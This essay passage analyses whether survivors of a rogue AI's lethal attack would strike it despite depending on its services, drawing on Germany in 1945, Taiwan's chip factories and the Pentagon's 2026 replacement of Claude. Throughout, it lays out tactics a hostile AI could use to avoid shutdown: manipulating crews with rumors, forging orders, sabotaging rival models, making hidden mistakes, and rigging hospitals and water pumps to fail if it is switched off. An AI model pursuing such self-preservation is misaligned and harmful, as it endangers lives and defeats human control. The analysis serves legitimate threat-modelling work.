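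Survivors would fear their enemy more as the Soviet Union did in 1941 than as Germany did in 1945. But if the AI had spread around the world, they would have no safe region like the Urals to retreat to. They could try a digital evacuation, copying hospital records and other essential data to computers that the AI can't reach and then destroying the data centers. Data is much easier to move than a tank factory, as companies in the Gulf found in March 2026. But a copy of the AI might be hidden in the data, a risk the Soviets didn't face when they moved factory machinery.

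Neither country's experience therefore predicts what these survivors would do. The closest match may be the soldiers at Strehla, who were terrified, had no room left to retreat and were willing to kill their own people to escape. This suggests that the survivors' dependence on infrastructure would protect the AI less than Germany's dependence on its factories protected them.

### The people who would have to do it

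The German case shows that a leader's decision to strike may not be carried out. Hitler had no doubts about destroying Germany's infrastructure, but his order failed in many places because it depended on thousands of people who didn't want to starve. An AI could be protected in the same way even if every president and prime minister wanted to destroy it.

The effect of a few refusals depends on the target. Each bridge or factory that Germans spared was useful by itself. An AI might be able to recover using a single spared site.

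Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government orders crews to blow up 300 power stations. As in the first section's example, the strike would avert 10 million expected deaths and cause 3 million, or 10,000 per station. But it works only if every crew obeys, because the AI can recover using any one surviving station. If each crew independently has a 99 percent chance of obeying, the chance that all 300 do is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent. The strike would then avert about 490,000 deaths on average and still cause nearly 3 million, so the government shouldn't order it.

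Each crew's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. A crew that thinks each of the others is 99 percent likely to obey should blow up its station if the strike goes ahead, because there is a 5 percent chance that all the others will obey and its station will decide the outcome. If it thinks the figure is 97 percent, that chance falls to about one in 9,000. Blowing up the station would then avert about 1,100 deaths on average and cause 10,000. So a rumor that a few crews are wavering could make the others refuse, even if all of them want the AI destroyed. This problem disappears if each station's destruction contributes separately to the result, because each would then avert about 33,000 deaths and cause 10,000, whatever the other crews did.

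German disobedience also came very late. The National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall* quotes Kershaw's judgment that the failure to carry out the order was the first obvious sign of Hitler's waning authority. Officials had obeyed much worse orders for years, while the state was strong. After an AI attack, few officials might refuse a government that had kept its police and army together, but many might refuse one that had lost half its staff and couldn't pay the rest.

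A leader who expected people to refuse orders could choose a method that needs fewer of them. Shutting down a grid by hand takes many engineers, and most of them depend on its power. One secret police team was enough to destroy the Dnieper dam, and a missile crew hundreds of kilometers from the target wouldn't have to see the local hospital lose power. Expecting engineers to refuse could therefore lead a government to choose a strike over a reversible shutdown, even though the strike does more lasting harm.

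The AI could try to influence the same people. It wouldn't have to persuade a head of state if it could reach the engineers at one power station, tell them truthfully how many of their neighbors were on dialysis, and tell them that other crews were having doubts. It could also send out orders in a general's name, as Speer did.

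## Taiwan's chip factories as protection against attack

Many people in Taiwan hope that other countries' need for its chip factories will prevent a war. China claims the island and hasn't ruled out taking it by force, but companies all over the world rely on Taiwan's computer chips. This hope differs from the German case in 1945, when Germans spared factories they would need after a war they had already lost. People have argued for more than 25 years about whether Taiwan's factories protect it, and no other case of dependence as protection has had so much scrutiny.

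### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison (2000) argued in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* that Taiwan's electronics industry already gave it some protection from China, whether or not the United States built a missile shield in East Asia. Taiwan had become the third-largest producer of information technology hardware, after the United States and Japan. Addison expected an attack on Taiwan to reduce the value of technology companies elsewhere by trillions of dollars.

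The chip factories were supposed to protect Taiwan in two ways. China would hesitate to attack because, as Hsieh (2019) summarizes the argument, an attack would hurt its own economy. If China attacked anyway, other powers would step in to protect their supply of chips. Addison compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait. He thought the coalition had fought more for Kuwait's oil than for Kuwait. In 2000 he called American action to defend Taiwan "highly probable". By May 2001, after President Bush said the US military would protect the island, Addison called such action certain in the Taipei Times (2001).

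A rogue AI might also find protectors, such as a government that relied on it for medicine.

China hasn't invaded, but that is weak evidence for the theory, because it didn't invade before Taiwan made many chips either. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) calls the shield a myth, noting that Taiwan has been a semiconductor power for two decades at most, while the United States has wanted to keep the Chinese Communist Party from taking the island since 1945. In 1996, when China fired missiles into the Taiwan Strait before an election, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. Addison thought the deployment was partly a warning not to disrupt Taiwan's exports. A review of his documentary in the Taipei Times (2022) concedes that the US military presence may have done more than chips to keep that crisis from escalating.

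### How much the world depends on Taiwan

Most of the chips at issue come from the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design. TSMC had a record 72.5 percent of worldwide sales in this business in the second quarter of 2026, Focus Taiwan reported, citing the research firm TrendForce. That share includes older kinds of chips and chips made in TSMC's factories abroad.

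Taiwan's share of advanced chip production depends on which chips count as advanced. News reports often say that Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, a figure that dates from 2024 or earlier. TrendForce uses a broader definition. Its earlier count, reported by van Gerven, put Taiwan at 68 percent of the world's capacity for advanced chips and 80 percent for those that need the most sophisticated printing machines. According to SemiMedia, TrendForce now expects Taiwan's share of advanced output to fall to about 55 percent by 2030.

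TSMC's competitors Intel and Samsung both brought chips from their newest, 2-nanometer processes to market in early 2026, months before TSMC was due to (TechInsights, *McClean Report May 2026*, 2026). But they couldn't take over most of TSMC's orders if its factories stopped, because demand for AI has left the whole industry short of advanced capacity.

### A threat to destroy the factories

The silicon shield may not deter China if it could take the factories undamaged, because it might then gain chips by invading instead of losing them. McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*, an article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, proposed that Taiwan remove this incentive by threatening to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded.

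They doubted that the United States could still deter China by threatening to fight. A Chinese analyst with navy connections had told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. So they looked for ways to make an invasion not worthwhile for China even if it succeeded. Chinese factories produced only 6 percent of the chips China used in 2020, and losing TSMC would cripple China's technology companies in the middle of a war.

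McKinney and Harris saw that China might not believe Taiwan would wreck its own most valuable industry. They suggested a mechanism that would automatically destroy the factories if China invaded, and plans to evacuate the engineers. They cited Sweden, which threatened to destroy its iron mines to deter Nazi Germany. They also wanted Taiwan to prepare for guerrilla war and America's allies to prepare sanctions, because they didn't expect any single punishment to be enough.

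China's expected gain from invading Taiwan depends on the state of the factories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China would lose $1 trillion if the factories were gone and gain $500 billion if it captured them intact. Its leaders would also pay some amount to control Taiwan for reasons unrelated to chips. The table gives China's expected gain in billions of dollars, ignoring all the other costs of a war.

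| What Taiwan is worth to China apart from chips | No chance of intact factories | 50% chance | Certain to be intact |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $300 billion | −700 | 50 | 800 |
| $1,200 billion | 200 | 950 | 1,700 |

In the top row, a believable threat to destroy the factories prevents the invasion. Without the threat, China's dependence on chips could become a reason to invade. In the bottom row, China invades whatever happens to the factories.

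### Americans who would do it themselves

Some prominent Americans have since suggested that the United States would destroy the factories. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to President Trump, said that the United States and its allies would never let China have them, according to Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invades* (2023). O'Brien compared this to Britain's attack on the French fleet after France surrendered to Germany, which killed more than 1,000 sailors. He said he couldn't imagine the factories surviving intact, though he didn't say that a plan to destroy them existed.

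In May 2023 Congressman Seth Moulton said the United States should tell China it would "blow up TSMC" if China invaded. Michele Flournoy, a former defense official, objected at once that this would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. Taiwan's defense minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said his forces wouldn't tolerate anyone bombing the island's facilities, according to Taiwan News.

Other Taiwanese officials considered the threat unnecessary because China couldn't run the factories. Chen Ming-tong, then head of the National Security Bureau, compared the industry to a hen that would lay no golden eggs for China, according to Semafor. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan's own military needs advanced chips for its missiles, so destroying TSMC would weaken the island's defense. It recommends an embargo on chip sales to China instead.

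The talk of demolition also gave China useful propaganda. *China-origin disinformation campaign stoke Taiwan fears over microchips* (SOAS China Institute, 2023) reports that Doublethink Lab, which studies disinformation, found about 2,900 suspicious items from Chinese sources beginning in December 2021, many of them about TSMC. One message was that the United States would blow up the company. A rogue AI could likewise use a government's plan to bomb data centers as propaganda, just by showing it to people whose hospitals used those centers.

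### Stopping the machines from abroad

An invader might capture the factories undamaged and still get no chips. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch company ASML could remotely disable the extreme ultraviolet machines that print TSMC's most advanced chips. ASML is the only company that makes these machines. According to the Bangkok Post's version of the report, ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could disable them remotely. The information came from anonymous sources, and ASML and TSMC declined to comment. The shut-off covers only the extreme ultraviolet machines, but even if nobody uses it, those machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts.

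TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, had already told CNN that nobody could control TSMC by force, because an invasion would make its factories "non-operable".

ASML could presumably restart disabled machines if the invader left, so a threat to disable them is more believable than a threat to blow them up. But the world's supply of chips would stop either way, and much of Flournoy's $2 trillion would be lost even if every building survived.

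### Whether Beijing cares enough about chips

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that both sides of this debate overrate chips. China wanted Taiwan before semiconductors existed and would want it just as much if it were a poor farming island. If China's leaders decide to invade, they will already have accepted the economic damage. That puts them in the bottom row of the table, where what happens to the factories makes no difference.

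McKinney and Harris grant that China might one day invade at any cost, but reply that its leaders have other important aims, including economic growth and stability at home, and have put up with Taiwan's separation for decades. In 1975 Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger that he wouldn't take Taiwan back even if the Americans offered it, because it was full of counter-revolutionaries and "not wantable". The remark suggests that Chinese leaders can wait, but Mao made it long before China needed Taiwan's chips, so it isn't evidence that needing them deters an invasion.

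China is also trying to depend less on Taiwan's factories. The Dutch government doesn't allow ASML to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and Beijing has made technological self-sufficiency a priority. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with chips that its supplier had made using older equipment. Invading Taiwan wouldn't deprive China of chips that export controls already keep out, so the controls may weaken Taiwan's protection even as they slow China's military.

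### Factories in Arizona

TSMC announced a $12 billion project in Arizona in May 2020. It had raised its planned investment to $165 billion by March 2025 and $265 billion by July 2026. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced another $100 billion at a ceremony near Phoenix on 4 December 2026, but EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) notes that the company's formal statements still gave the lower total. TSMC expects the Arizona campus to eventually make chips with its forthcoming A14 process (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*).

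This matters most for Addison's second form of protection. If American companies could get enough chips from Arizona, the United States would lose less by letting China take Taiwan. China's losses would barely change, since factories in Arizona wouldn't make up for them unless the United States chose to supply its enemy.

The Taiwanese government has tried to keep both the investment and the shield. In July 2026 it promised to work to keep TSMC's most advanced technology on the island, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). President Trump had claimed that the United States could get half of the global chip market, and Economy Minister Kung Ming-hsin answered that American capacity would never match Taiwan's. *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026) reports that Kung pointed to plans for 16 plants in Taiwan.

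In November 2026, Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Taiwan was an "indispensable" partner in America's AI ambitions. China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026) reports that the State Department replied by praising Taiwan as a trading partner and welcoming the factories in Arizona.

Lyle Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, has the opposite worry, that the investment may give the United States a larger economic interest in defending Taiwan and could come to look like a bribe. He thinks the United States shouldn't fight China over chip factories.

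Both effects are possible, but the Arizona factories' output should eventually matter more than the goodwill they create. They don't make enough chips for that yet. Only the first factory is in volume production, and the second should follow in 2027. If TrendForce's forecast is right, Taiwan will still make more than half of the world's advanced chips in 2030, and a country that suddenly lost half its supply would be in serious trouble.

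### When dependence protects a supplier

The debate over Taiwan suggests that dependence deters an attack only under certain conditions. The attacker must know that it can't get a substitute soon. It must value the supply more than what it hopes to gain by attacking, and it must be unable to capture the supplier intact. Some of these conditions would hold more easily for a rogue AI than for Taiwan, but the AI might be much easier to replace.

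TSMC began making chips in volume in Arizona about four and a half years after announcing the project, with all its suppliers working normally. Survivors who already had another suitable AI model could start using it much sooner, though the Pentagon's attempt to stop using Claude in 2026 suggests that changing suppliers can be harder than expected. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that losing the AI's services would kill 100,000 people a month until a substitute was ready. *C* would be 400,000 if the substitute took four months and 5.4 million if it took as long as the Arizona factory. With the first section's values for *e* and *H*, a strike would save lives if *q* were above 1.6 percent in the first case and above about 22 percent in the second.

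An AI would therefore gain a lot from sabotaging its competitors, as Sable does. A strike could also destroy the computers a replacement would need. The survivors would then be like TSMC's customers, who can find other advanced chipmakers but not enough spare capacity.

Addison feared that Chinese officers might not understand how much depended on Taiwan's factories, though he trusted President Jiang Zemin, an engineer, to understand this. Survivors might likewise not realize how much they depended on an AI that planned fuel deliveries out of sight. The AI could show them by stopping the deliveries for a day, but this would also reveal how much control it had and give people a day's practice at managing without it.

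In deciding whether to attack Taiwan, China's leaders would have to weigh national unity against money, and they may refuse to treat the two as comparable. Survivors who wanted to save lives would be weighing lives against lives, since the AI's services keep people alive and a strike might prevent more killing. They could therefore choose not to strike in order to keep those services, whereas the Council on Foreign Relations expects Beijing to refuse to give up unity for money. Survivors who mainly wanted revenge would behave more like the Chinese leaders the Council describes.

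A captured AI would be easier to run than a captured chip factory. Anyone with the AI's weights can run it on ordinary AI hardware, whereas the factory would need spare parts from the Dutch company ASML. But the survivors would also have to get useful work out of the AI. An uncooperative AI could deliberately make subtle mistakes, and in medicine people might not notice them for months.

An AI could also make its own version of the Broken Nest threat by arranging for hospital servers and water pumps to fail permanently if anyone switched it off. This would add little to the harm from a strike, which would destroy many of those services anyway. But it could make a gentler measure just as deadly. In the first section's example, a reversible shutdown prevented 30 percent of future deaths and killed 200,000 people, so it was worth doing when *q* was only 0.1. If the shutdown killed 3 million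 people instead, it would be worth doing only when *q* was above 0.2.

An automatic trigger would make the threat easier to believe, but a storm that cut the AI's power might set it off. That would kill people who had done nothing and leave the AI with fewer hostages. Survivors could weaken the threat by keeping copies of hospital software offline and learning to run the pumps by hand.

### A supplier that its customers fear

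Taiwan hasn't attacked the countries that buy its chips, and they want TSMC to keep working. Even the Americans who talk of blowing it up would do so only to keep it from China. But if a rogue AI had killed many of its customers, the survivors might see its continued existence as the danger. Those who expected to fight it eventually would have a reason to strike before they became even more dependent on it.

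The AI would also find it harder than Taiwan would to attract defenders. Addison expected the United States to fight for Taiwan as it had for Kuwait, and in both cases the supplier was the victim. Few governments would want to risk their soldiers for an AI that had killed a tenth of their people, though they might if they didn't know what it had done. In the Sable story, a country that blamed the human researcher for the plague could see an attack on Sable's data centers as an attack on its patients, and send its air force to defend the data centers.

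## The Pentagon's attempt to stop using Claude in 2026

In February 2026 the US government gave the Pentagon six months to replace Anthropic's Claude, after calling the company a security risk. The replacement seems to have taken about seven months, and the military used Claude in a war in the meantime. By comparison, companies that lost Taiwan's chips might wait years to get enough from elsewhere.

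The military started using Claude in 2024. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it was the first of the most advanced AI models to run on the government's classified networks. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that attack without human involvement, but the Pentagon refused to accept limits on any lawful use. After Anthropic rejected a final demand on 26 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries.

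### The court cases

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one of them, along with the bans on other agencies and on contractors' unrelated business with the company. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record for its actions "slim". But the Pentagon could still stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

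On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the opinion. The majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working, whatever their motive. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop deception and sabotage, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

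On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support a week later. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

None of this slowed the removal much. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court's reason, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, was that a financial risk to one company mattered less than having judges manage the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict". By the September ruling, the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to other models.

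### Still in use during a war

Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately but allowed a six-month phase-out, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove it "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, which made the deadline 2 September.

*Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cites a CBS News report that the US military used Claude in its war with Iran after Trump's order. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to something else, according to *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (Bloomberg, 2026). *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times,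 2026) reports that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements in June.

On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's technology, told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes this as a migration of the military's classified systems. So about a tenth of the work was still running on Claude eight days after the deadline. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon had exempted some critical missions, extended the deadline or missed it.

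A month later, on 11 October, Shyam Sankar said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude without operational impact. Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, whose Maven Smart System had included Claude, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*. His claim fits Michael's schedule, so the removal was probably complete by then, well before December.

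The claim that the transition had no operational impact deserves more doubt, because Palantir sells the Pentagon the system that had to change, and Michael, who said the transition had "been great", wrote the memorandum making the case against Anthropic. Michael also said that people using Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. That may well be true, but an outsider would need to know about delayed missions and mistakes to check whether the change did any harm, and the military would presumably keep those secret.

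### Why it took months

The Pentagon had rival models to choose from, but it couldn't use them straight away. Claude was already approved for classified networks and built into other companies' software. Its replacements also needed approval. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT went through months of security testing just to be approved for unclassified work.

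The Pentagon still needed an AI model while it waited, though not necessarily Claude, because it would have struggled to go back to planning by hand. Sankar said that 50 people once needed two weeks to plan 1,000 strikes for a single day, and that one person with AI can do it in four hours. By his figures, AI cuts the work from 4,000 hours to four, assuming 40-hour weeks. Sankar has an interest in making the software sound impressive, but even if AI cuts the work only tenfold, a military at war would struggle to find ten times as many planners.

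Nobody knew everywhere Claude was in use either. The appeals court noted that Hegseth had chosen "a clean break" partly to avoid the delay of examining every possible use of Claude by every major contractor. A complete ban is quick to announce, but someone still has to find each use before removing it. Survivors who couldn't tell which of their services relied on a rogue AI might also choose a complete shutdown because a selective one would take too long to plan. The difficulty of separating the AI from other systems could then lead to a harsher response instead of protecting the AI.

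The Pentagon could have taken less than seven months. Ireland's health service switched off all its computers in a morning because ransomware was destroying its files, whereas Claude was doing useful work for the Pentagon throughout the dispute. If officials had caught Claude sabotaging missions, they could presumably have cut it off the same day and put up with slower planning. Seven months is therefore a rough estimate of how long a large organization takes to replace an AI that it feels safe using in the meantime.

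### Dependence as a reason to leave

The Pentagon's need for Claude delayed its removal but was also part of the argument for removing it. Michael wrote in his memorandum that an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor used Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record connect the episode with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that it raised concerns that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

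Those doubts mattered because the military relied on Claude, and greater reliance meant Anthropic could do more harm by withdrawing it. Hegseth put this more strongly, writing that American troops would "never be held hostage" by technology companies, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic still shaped Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". In other words, the military might be able to keep running an old copy without the company's help, but it would soon want a better one.

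Two weeks before the break, a senior official said that cutting ties with Anthropic was possible but that "there'll have to be an orderly replacement", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). On this evidence, dependence on Claude didn't stop the government from dropping it, but did affect how quickly it did so and perhaps how politely officials talked about the move beforehand.

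An AI that tried to protect itself by becoming essential would run a similar risk. Officials might start looking for a replacement because they disliked depending on it so heavily, even if they didn't suspect it was hostile. The AI could avoid this by hiding how much they needed it, but then their dependence wouldn't deter them from switching it off.

### Whether survivors could afford a handover

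The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's terms and its control over Claude. It wasn't responding to an attack by Claude, so waiting to replace it seemed fairly safe. Survivors of an AI attack who waited would be relying on an AI they suspected of killing people to run their services while they prepared a replacement.

Suppose, as in the Taiwan example, that losing the AI's services would kill 100,000 people a month until a substitute was ready. If the substitute took seven months, switching the AI off at once would kill 700,000 people. A handover like the Pentagon's would prevent those deaths, but the AI could attack before the handover was complete.

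In the first section's example, acting before an attack would prevent 25 million deaths. If the risk of an attack were 0.4 percent a month, it would add up to about 2.8 percent over seven months. Switching the AI off immediately would then prevent 0.028 × 25 million = 700,000 expected deaths, as many as it would cause. At any higher risk, the survivors shouldn't wait. After a mass killing, they would struggle to convince themselves that the monthly risk was below 0.4 percent.

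The risk would probably also change over time. The government gave six months' public notice of its plan to replace Claude. A hostile AI with that warning would have a strong reason to attack before the deadline or sabotage the handover.

Removing an AI from one organization also leaves it running everywhere else. In April, while the Pentagon's ban was in force, other federal agencies could still use Claude, and so could defense contractors in work that wasn't for the Pentagon, as MeriTalk reported. One US official told Vincent in September about paying for Claude at home and doing in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. (The official blamed the limits of the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal, where users couldn't build AI agents, so this says little about how good the replacement models were.)

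If Claude had been a rogue AI, removing it from the Pentagon's networks would have prevented only harm that required access to those networks. Someone would still have had to shut it down in commercial data centers. The government can stop using a product without anyone's permission, but Colgan and colleagues doubt that officials could quickly and legally cut the power to an AI that had escaped.

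### When rival models can take over

Sankar said that by October the Pentagon was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) such as Nvidia's Nemotron. People building software on Palantir's system choose which model to use. Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, because another company's model might become better.

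This kind of competition weakens the protection that any single AI gets from being useful, because *C* is lower when a substitute is ready sooner. Customers also have commercial reasons to want easy switching. Sankar credited Palantir's commercial growth to letting customers change models, and those customers presumably wanted this for reasons unrelated to rogue AI.

The table continues the example above. The five years are a guess at how long it would take to train people to do the work.

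| What survivors stop using | Time until something else does the work | Deaths (*C*) | Worth doing if *q* is above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One AI, with rivals already approved and connected | 1 month | 100,000 | 0.4% |
| One AI, with rivals not yet connected | 7 months | 700,000 | 2.8% |
| Every advanced AI | 5 years | 6 million | 24% |

The last row is probably too optimistic, because giving up every model would interrupt far more services than giving up one. But it may be the most realistic row after an attack. The Pentagon wanted different contract terms, so it could trust a competitor of Anthropic that agreed to them. If survivors were afraid of what an AI wanted, no company could reassure them by signing a contract.

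Survivors might have good reasons to distrust every model. Companies train their models in similar ways, so a flaw that made one hostile could be in the others. The rogue AI might also have tampered with its competitors, as Sable does when it replaces Sable-mini's weights.

Rival suppliers help less if their models are likely to fail together. Suppose a government uses four models, each with a 5 percent chance of being hostile. If these chances are independent, there is about a 19 percent chance that at least one model is hostile, but only a 1 in 160,000 chance that all four are. The government is more likely to have a hostile AI on its networks than if it used one model, but it will almost certainly have a safe one to replace it with. If any flaw that makes one model hostile would be in all four, there is a 5 percent chance that they are all hostile, and having four suppliers doesn't help.

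Even with independent risks, the survivors would have to work out which models were safe. If they couldn't, they might switch off all four and lose the work of three harmless ones. A rogue AI could try to confuse them by making its rivals look guilty, since people who felt they had no safe substitute might keep the AI they had. That could easily backfire, because the same fear would raise *q* for the AI they were already using, and at a *q* of 40 percent they should give up every model in the table.

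Survivors might also accept older models than the Pentagon would. A military competing with China wants the newest model, but a government trying to get fuel to hospitals could manage with a two-year-old one, if it had a copy from before the rogue AI existed. Governments could prepare by keeping older models from several companies offline, with enough computers to run them. They would also have to practice using the models, because a stored model that nobody had connected to the fuel depots could take months to become useful, as the Pentagon's replacements did.
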